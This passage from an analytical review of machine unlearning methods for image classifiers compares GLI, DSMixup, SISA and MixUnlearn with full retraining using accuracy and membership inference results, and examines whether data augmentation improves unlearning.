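| SVHN | Forgotten | 75.38% | 67.91% | 65.03% | 76.08% | 75.89% |
| MNIST | Test | 99.13% | 99.01% | 98.97% | 99.03% | 98.60% |
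| MNIST | Forgotten | 98.83% | 98.44% | 98.51% | 99.70% | 98.70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Test | 90.45% | 90.01% | 88.77% | 90.46% | 90.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Forgotten | 92.34% | 90.89% | 88.15% | 96.30% | 93.01% |

The right target for accuracy on the forgotten images is the retrained model's figure in the same row, not its test accuracy. The two would match if the forget set were drawn from all classes. They differ here because the forgotten images come only from classes that lost 40% of their training data, and some classes are harder than others. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the original models also did worse on training images than on test images, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the random crops and flips they applied during training.

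On CIFAR-10, GLI left accuracy on the forgotten images 5.4 points above the target, which was the retrained model's accuracy on the same images. The GLI model was also more accurate on the forgotten images than on the retained ones (83.26% against 79.19%), while the retrained model was less accurate on the forgotten images (77.85% against 84.15%). So GLI removed little of the advantage that the forgotten images had gained from training, and it lowered accuracy somewhat on the retained images.

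GLI looks much better on SVHN, where its accuracy was within two points of the retrained model's on the retained, forgotten and test images. The membership inference attack gave a very different result, though by accuracy alone this would count as nearly perfect unlearning.

MNIST is a weak test of these methods because a network that has never seen the forgotten digits still classifies almost all of them correctly, so forgetting can barely affect accuracy. GLI, DSMixup and SISA all came within 0.2 percentage points of retraining in test accuracy. On the forgotten digits, however, the retrained model misclassified 1.17% and the GLI model only 0.30%.

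Peng and colleagues also varied the share of images removed from classes 5 to 9, from 10% to 40%. GLI's gap from retraining generally grew with this share, as did the other baselines' gaps. GLI may therefore do better on small deletion requests than it does in these tables.

### Where DSMixup loses accuracy

DSMixup never recognised a removed class, as expected of a method that retrains without it. On the remaining classes, its accuracy was more than 22 points below full retraining in both CIFAR-10 tests and about 12 points below on SVHN.

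Part of this loss comes from SISA's small shards. Both tests are also a bad case for DSMixup, because the removed images are spread across all the shards, so the whole ensemble is trained on blends. After only a few deletions, DSMixup's accuracy should be closer to SISA's.

On CIFAR-10, DSMixup was worse than SISA at class removal but better at data removal. DSMixup's accuracy barely differed between the two, while SISA's fell from 73.01% on class removal to 54.49% on data removal. SISA's accuracy fell less on SVHN, from 92.04% to 82.98%, and DSMixup's again changed little, from 82.31% to 81.48%. SISA's poor result on data removal is therefore the one that needs explaining.

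Overfitting may partly explain why SISA had lower test accuracy than DSMixup in the data-level test on CIFAR-10. SISA classified 66.81% of the retained training images correctly but only 54.49% of the test images, while DSMixup scored 58.19% on the training images and 63.44% on the test images. Blending seems to have made the training images harder to fit but helped the models generalize to new images. This would be a benefit of mixup, but it doesn't explain why SISA was much better at class removal.

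Uneven class sizes could also have lowered SISA's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SISA scored below 55% in both tests that removed many images from half the classes, including 53.02% in the wrong-label test, which removed 60% of the images in five classes. It scored 73% in the test that left nine equal classes. Still, the imbalance in the data-level test is mild, with 3,000 images left in each reduced class and 5,000 in each of the others. The single retrained network lost no accuracy from it, so an 18-point drop for SISA is surprising.

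### How to read the attack results

The second measure is the success rate of a membership inference attack. Choi and colleagues took 50% as the ideal in the face tests. Peng and colleagues instead use the retrained model's rate as the target, as *Label-Agnostic Forgetting* does.

| Test | Dataset | Retrained | SISA | DSMixup | GLI | MixUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class removal | CIFAR-10 | 67.98% | 51.53% | 50.83% | 73.03% | 68.30% |
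| Class removal | SVHN | 59.63% | 62.45% | 50.62% | 86.10% | 59.97% |
| Class removal | MNIST | 26.56% | 50.24% | 25.01% | 61.37% | 27.13% |
| Class removal | Fashion-MNIST | 38.04% | 49.80% | 35.33% | 60.93% | 38.15% |
| Data removal | CIFAR-10 | 57.42% | 37.88% | 51.12% | 73.37% | 57.45% |
| Data removal | SVHN | 58.58% | 51.03% | 52.26% | 78.48% | 58.11% |
| Data removal | MNIST | 49.63% | 34.89% | 47.28% | 39.27% | 49.53% |
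| Data removal | Fashion-MNIST | 47.35% | 31.41% | 49.92% | 50.19% | 47.36% |

The retrained model never trained on the forgotten images, yet its values range from 26.56% to 67.98%. The design of the attack can explain this. Peng and colleagues cite a 2017 attack in which the attacker trains imitation models on known data, learns how their outputs for training images differ from their outputs for other images, and applies this rule to the real model. If a success means that the attack labels a forgotten image as training data, 50% has no special meaning. If it means a correct guess about equal numbers of training and other images, a rule learned from imitation models can still be systematically wrong about the real one. Peng and colleagues don't specify which definition they used, but under either one, the retrained model's values are what the attack returns for a model that never trained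 on the forgotten images.

Suppose the attack labels a photo as training data if the model classifies it with more than 80% confidence. The animal shelter retrains its classifier without the 100 withdrawn cat photos. The new model may still classify 57 of them with more than 80% confidence, because they look like the cat photos that stayed. The attack would then have a 57% success rate on the withdrawn photos, even though the new model was not trained on any of them.

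Now suppose the shelter uses four sharded models and averages their confidence. For a photo of one of the withdrawn cats, they give 95%, 75%, 60% and 70%, which averages to 75%, so the attack no longer labels the photo as training data. With enough photos like it, the rate could fall to 38% because the classifier is less confident, even though the deletion is the same.

This is why a low attack success rate for SISA or DSMixup doesn't mean that the deletion failed, even though it is far from the retrained model's, or that the deletion worked better. After the MNIST zeros were removed, the attack's success rate was 50.24% on SISA and 25.01% on DSMixup. If Peng and colleagues ran both methods as intended, neither ensemble had trained on any zeros, so the 25-point difference must come from how the ensembles were built and trained.

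The figures are more informative for GLI, because it starts from a model that did train on the forgotten images. In the data-level test, the attack was more successful against GLI than against the retrained model, by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on SVHN. The SVHN result is more interesting because GLI's accuracies there were almost the same as the retrained model's. The most likely explanation is that GLI left the model unusually confident about the images it was supposed to forget.

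Another possible explanation is that training on perturbed images changed the model's confidence in general, including for images it never saw. Running the attack on unseen images from the same classes would distinguish the two explanations. A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that GLI forgot. On MNIST, the rate was 39.27%, about ten points below the retrained model's, but GLI's model still classified the forgotten digits too accurately. The contrast with GLI's strong forgetting scores on faces may come from the attack, the data or the settings.

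### Results on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues also ran the baselines on the pretrained Vision Transformer that they used to test MixUnlearn on ImageNet photos.

| Data removed | Measure | Retrained | SISA | DSMixup | GLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Accuracy on retained classes | 78.17% | 70.50% | 68.88% | 74.78% |
| 100 classes | Accuracy on removed classes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30.41% |
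| 80% of the photos in 500 classes | Test accuracy | 72.58% | 68.14% | 65.14% | 68.14% |
| 80% of the photos in 500 classes | Accuracy on forgotten photos | 58.63% | 38.24% | 76.14% | 69.24% |

GLI again left the model with much of what it had learned about the removed classes. On this task, so did three other approximate methods, including a version of LAF with an extra repair step. Models unlearned with those three still recognised between 23% and 26% of the photos in the removed classes.

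When individual photos were forgotten, DSMixup did 11 points better on them than on the test photos, which is hard to believe. An exact method like DSMixup has never trained on the forgotten photos, and these come from classes with only about eight training photos left. DSMixup should therefore do worse on them than on the test photos, as the retrained model does.

A simple calculation makes the problem clearer. Half of the 1,000 classes lost most of their photos and half lost none, so test accuracy should be roughly the average of the accuracies on the two halves. For a model that never trained on the forgotten photos, accuracy on them is a good estimate for the first half. Accuracy on the untouched half should then be about

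2 × test accuracy − accuracy on forgotten photos

This gives a plausible 86.5% for the retrained model. It gives 54.1% for DSMixup, so the model would be much worse at classes with all their photos than at classes with only a fifth of theirs. It gives 98.0% for SISA, which is higher than SISA's 91.41% accuracy on its training photos.

Either these figures contain errors or the two ensembles didn't work as described. If DSMixup's figure is correct, some forgotten photos may have entered the blends, which would mean this version of DSMixup wasn't exact. The CIFAR-10 results show no sign of this, because DSMixup was less accurate there on the forgotten images than on the test images.

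### How fair the comparison was

Peng and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because MixUnlearn is their own method. They also tuned it much more than GLI or DSMixup. The values they list for its five main settings allow 2,500 combinations. For GLI they list only the number of perturbation steps, and for DSMixup only the choice to mix shards in pairs. They otherwise kept the settings from the original papers where they could, but Choi and colleagues had chosen GLI's settings for face photos. A different learning rate might have made GLI forget more, though perhaps with a larger loss of accuracy.

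Across the eight tests on the four smaller datasets, MixUnlearn's attack results differ from the retrained model's by only 0.24 points on average. Given the reported variation between runs, two sets of five runs of the same method would differ by about 0.8 points. MixUnlearn's losses contain no information about the retrained model, so a match this close probably means that Peng and colleagues tuned its settings by comparing the results with retraining. A company that wants to avoid retraining couldn't do that, so it would be safer to treat MixUnlearn's lead over GLI as an upper estimate.

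GLI's failure to remove a class is less likely to be caused by tuning, because it appears on all four small datasets and on ImageNet, and GLI's training step gives a clear reason to expect it. The evidence for the exact size of DSMixup's accuracy loss is weaker, because Peng and colleagues don't report the number of shards. Their accuracy tables also don't account for DSMixup's faster retraining.

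*Label-Agnostic Forgetting* offers a partial check because it reports the same two tests for retraining and SISA. On CIFAR-10, it reports 87.01% for retraining and 73.52% for SISA after class removal, and 87.20% and 54.30% after data removal. All four figures are within about half a percentage point of those from Peng and colleagues, so SISA's steep fall between the tests appears in both sets of results.

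The two papers aren't fully independent, however. For the wrong-label test on SVHN, their results for retraining, SISA and two other methods are identical to the last decimal, including the standard deviations, so Peng and colleagues seem to have copied them from the earlier paper. The earlier paper also reports identical class-removal results on SVHN for SISA and for LAF with repair, probably because of a copying error in one of them.

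No such check exists for GLI or DSMixup, which the 2024 paper doesn't test, and nobody seems to have independently replicated this comparison. A good replication would compare GLI at several learning rates with plain fine-tuning, and DSMixup with SISA at the same stated number of shards. Adding UNSIR to the class-level test would also compare all three methods on the same models for the first time.

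## Standard image augmentation as an aid to unlearning

UNSIR and GLI alter images to make a model forget, but most image classifiers already train on cropped, flipped or recoloured photos. If this ordinary augmentation also made forgetting easier, a company could improve an existing unlearning method just by changing its training settings.

Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, tested this idea with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each model for 200 epochs, chose a random 10% or 50% of the training images as the forget set, and ran each unlearning method for ten epochs. In a separate test, they removed a whole class.

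### Seven settings and three methods

The first setting has no augmentation. The second, which is the usual one in unlearning research, applies random crops and horizontal flips. Each of the other five adds one technique to the crops and flips:

- RandAugment applies a fixed number of randomly chosen changes.
- AutoAugment applies sequences of changes that an automated search found to work well.
- Random Erasing removes a random rectangle from the image.
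- TrivialAugment applies one simple change at random strength, such as a rotation or a colour shift.
- AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. Unlike mixup, it never combines two different images.

Two of the three unlearning methods are familiar baselines. Fine-tuning trains only on the retained images, and the random-label method trains on the retained images plus the images to be forgotten, which are given random labels. The third, SalUn (Saliency Unlearning), finds the parameters that matter most for the images to be forgotten and mainly changes those.

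### The average gap

Falcao and Cordeiro judge each result by its average gap to the retrained model:

average gap = (|Δ_forget| + |Δ_retain| + |Δ_test| + |Δ_attack|) / 4

Each Δ is the difference, in percentage points, between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set, the test set or a membership inference attack. Here is the calculation for SalUn after it removed 10% of CIFAR-100, with crops and flips only:

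| Measure | Retrained | SalUn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forgotten images | 25.32% | 55.18% | 29.86 |
| Accuracy on retained images | 99.98% | 99.05% | 0.93 |
| Test accuracy | 74.42% | 67.51% | 6.91 |
| Attack result | 50.90% | 90.00% | 39.10 |

The differences add up to 76.80, so the average gap is 19.20 points.

The paper calls the first measure accuracy, but the figures only make sense as error rates. The retrained model's 25.32% is almost the same as its error on the test images, 25.58%, as it should be for a random forget set. The paper's description of a low attack result as better protection can't be right either, because fine-tuning scores 12.30% on this task and is unlikely to protect the forgotten images better than retraining without them. The attack result is probably the share of forgotten images that the attack classifies as unseen. Neither correction affects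 the gap, which uses only the size of each difference.

However, ignoring the gap's direction hides the important difference between forgetting too much and forgetting too little. SalUn's gap is large because it forgot too much. It misclassified more than half of the forgotten images, while the retrained model misclassified a quarter. Fine-tuning has a gap of 15.62 points on the same task because it forgot very little, misclassifying only 2.62% of the forgotten images.

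### Where augmentation helped and where it did harm

The paper gives full figures for two of the seven settings, crops and flips alone and the same with TrivialAugment. These are the average gaps, calculated from the four printed differences in each case:

| Data removed | SalUn: crop and flip | SalUn: TrivialAugment | Random labels: crop and flip | Random labels: TrivialAugment | Fine-tuning: crop and flip | Fine-tuning: TrivialAugment |
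|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.22 | 2.15 | 1.82 | 3.65 | 3.42 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.95 | 4.25 | 5.77 | 3.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 19.20 | 7.81 | 22.68 | 11.49 | 15.62 | 10.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 18.61 | 11.32 | 21.96 | 14.02 | 21.68 | 14.02 |

On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment narrowed the gap for every method by 34% to 59%. On CIFAR-10, it helped only fine-tuning. At the 10% forget rate, it doubled the gap for random labels and nearly doubled it for SalUn. SalUn's gap at the 50% rate hardly changed.

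Falcao and Cordeiro give the reduction for SalUn on CIFAR-100 as 40.12% at the lower forget rate and 18.61% at the higher one, but the values in the table give 59% and 39%. The number 18.61 is also SalUn's average gap at the higher rate without TrivialAugment, so they may have mistakenly reported it as a percentage reduction.

The results for the other five settings appear only in bar charts. Training without augmentation was consistently the worst choice when the forget set was random. TrivialAugment was the best on CIFAR-100, and also the best for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Falcao and Cordeiro say the choice of augmentation matters less for SalUn and random labels on CIFAR-10 because the gaps were already small. The gaps are indeed small in absolute terms, but the table shows that adding TrivialAugment to crops and flips mostly made the results worse for those two methods.

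Removing a whole class gave less consistent results. Fine-tuning again improved most with TrivialAugment. SalUn improved more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and AugMix helped it most. Augmentation did not help random labels, and in some cases it widened the gap.

The extra augmentation took almost no time. On CIFAR-10 with 10% removed, SalUn took 5.4 minutes without TrivialAugment and 5.5 minutes with it, compared with about 51 minutes for retraining.

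*Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, by Falcao and Cordeiro, reports an earlier and smaller test on medical images. It compared no augmentation, crops and flips, and crops and flips with RandAugment. Adding RandAugment improved SalUn in most cases, but on two of the three datasets SalUn's average gap with crops and flips was already below 2 points, which left little to improve. The third dataset, of tissue images, had larger gaps but unstable results. The retrained model scored 87.77% on the test images with 10% of its training data removed and 91.80% with half removed, so a difference of a few points on this dataset may be due to chance.

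### The memorisation explanation

Falcao and Cordeiro believe that augmentation helps because it reduces memorisation. A network that sees exactly the same photo 200 times can learn to recognise it by accidental details, such as a bright pixel in one corner. If the photo is cropped, turned or recoloured differently each time, those details become unreliable, and the network must rely more on features that other photos share. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) explains why this should matter for deletion: unlearning only has to remove what the model memorised from the deleted examples, because information that the remaining examples also support can stay.

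Researchers measure this with a memorisation score, which *APEX* (2026) describes as a comparison between models trained with and without one example. For an image x with label y, it is

mem(x) = P(correct on x | trained with x) − P(correct on x | trained without x)

Suppose the animal shelter has a photo of an ordinary tabby. Models trained on it classify it correctly 99% of the time and models trained without it 97%, so its score is 0.02. For a photo of a hairless cat, the figures might be 98% and 30%, which gives 0.68. Deleting the tabby photo should change almost nothing, while deleting the hairless cat photo should change the model's answer for that photo most of the time.

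There is good evidence that augmentation reduces memorisation. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) ran a strong membership inference attack on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR data. While wrongly flagging only 0.1% of images outside the training set, the attack identified 19.56% of training images when the model had trained without augmentation, 0.33% with crops and flips, and 0.18% with every technique they tried.

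TrivialAugment may have more to do than those figures suggest, even though they show crops and flips removing nearly all of the problem. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that the same kind of attack identified 8.47% of the CIFAR-10 training images when models were trained with crops and flips, and 0.78% with stronger augmentation. The two studies probably differ because their models fitted the training data to different degrees. The crop-and-flip model in the first study classified only 92.93% of its training images correctly, while the one in the second was severely overfitted, with a test loss about 714 times its training loss. Falcao and Cordeiro's retrained models classified nearly all of their training images correctly, so the second study is the better guide to their experiment.

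Augmentation can also hide memorisation from an attacker who looks only at the original photo. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that examines a set of altered copies. Against models trained with some kinds of augmentation, it succeeded more often than older attacks did against models trained without augmentation. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports a similar effect, since a model trained to recognise many versions of a photo does so with a consistency that reveals the photo was in its training data. Augmentation still seems to reduce leakage overall. In the tests for *Membership-Doctor* (2022), models trained with augmentation leaked less than the others even when the attacker used altered copies. Falcao and Cordeiro don't mention using altered copies in their attack, so their average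 gap may miss some remaining memorisation.

The other half of the explanation is that memorised images are harder to unlearn, for which *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. Each half is therefore plausible on its own, but that doesn't establish that reduced memorisation caused the smaller gaps on CIFAR-100.

### Why the experiment doesn't isolate the cause

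Falcao and Cordeiro used the same augmentation for the original training, the retraining and the unlearning. Changing the augmentation therefore changes how much the original model memorised, the retrained model that the unlearned model has to match, and the unlearning procedure itself.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the first change, the drop in memorisation. The retrained models classified almost all of their own training images correctly, and the original model presumably did the same with the forget set. The retrained model's error on the forgotten images therefore approximates their average memorisation score, although thousands of images were removed at once instead of one. On CIFAR-100 with 10% removed, this error was 25.32% with crops and flips and 22.67% with TrivialAugment. The amount to forget fell by about a tenth, while SalUn's average gap fell by 59%. On CIFAR-10,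 the amount to forget fell by about a sixth, but SalUn's gap grew. Less memorisation doesn't seem to fully explain the changes in SalUn's gap, although accuracy is a coarse measure and the model's confidence may have changed more.

The change in reference model doesn't explain the improvement either. SalUn's CIFAR-100 result with TrivialAugment has an average gap of 5.04 points when compared with the model retrained on crops and flips, even smaller than the 7.81 in the table.

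The memorisation account fits fine-tuning best, because fine-tuning forgot too little and TrivialAugment made it forget more. SalUn and random labels forgot too much on CIFAR-100, and having less memorisation to remove doesn't directly explain why they forgot less with TrivialAugment. A simpler possibility is that strong augmentation makes the wrong labels harder to learn during unlearning. The model trains on each forgotten image ten times in ten epochs, and if the image looks different every time, the model can't easily attach a random label to it. With TrivialAugment, the random-label method's error on the forgotten images fell from 65.80% to 35.23%, much closer to the retrained model's 22.67%. Its accuracy on the retained images also fell, from 98.98% to 95.93%, as one would expect if the model was fitting all the training data less closely.

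This could also explain the harm on CIFAR-10. With crops and flips, random labels had produced an error of 5.19% on the forgotten images, almost the same as the retrained model's 5.21%. There was no excess to correct, so a looser fit only lowered the accuracy on retained images, from 98.01% to 95.75%.

Two more experiments would distinguish between these explanations. One would use TrivialAugment for the original training but only crops and flips for unlearning, and the other would do the reverse. Each result would need to be compared with a reference model retrained with the same augmentation as the original model. The first combination should keep most of the benefit if memorisation is the main factor, and the second should if the unlearning step matters more.

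### Related tests since 2025

No study from 2026 seems to have run either experiment or repeated the comparison of the seven settings. Santana and Cordeiro compared five unlearning methods for removing wrongly labelled images, but they used crops and flips throughout.

*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of altered images. The researchers tested Deep Perturbation Learning, which calculates small changes to training images that should improve ordinary training, in the unlearning step on CIFAR-10. When they used it on retained images to protect accuracy, it met their criterion in only one of three runs and was not reliably better than training on unaltered images. These calculated changes are quite different from random crops and rotations, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever helps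 training will also help unlearning.

There is some evidence that the starting model affects unlearning. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to an early and a very late version of the same CIFAR-10 model. Forgetting was more selective from the late version, which generalised better. The late version also classified all of its training images correctly, while the early one classified only 79% of the retained images correctly, so better unlearning doesn't require a looser fit to the training data. Liang and Li also counted lower accuracy on the forgotten images as better, even though they removed only part of each class.

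### Models already trained without augmentation

A company that has yet to train its model has a fairly good case for using stronger augmentation. On CIFAR-100 it also raised the retrained model's test accuracy from 74.42% to 76.91%, so it may be worth using even if nobody asks for a deletion. The company should create the altered copies during training instead of saving them as separate files. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, found that similar images left in the training set can preserve a deleted image's influence even after full retraining, so any saved copies would also have to go into the forget set.

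A company that has already trained its model without augmentation can't undo the memorisation this way, because training again with augmentation but without the withdrawn photos would be full retraining. The company could still add augmentation to the unlearning step, which takes only a few minutes in tests of this size, but Falcao and Cordeiro didn't test that combination. If their memorisation explanation is right, it should help little. If strong augmentation works by restraining the unlearning step, it could help a lot with a method that forgets too much. It could also do harm, as TrivialAugment did on CIFAR-10, and the company would have no retrained model to check against.
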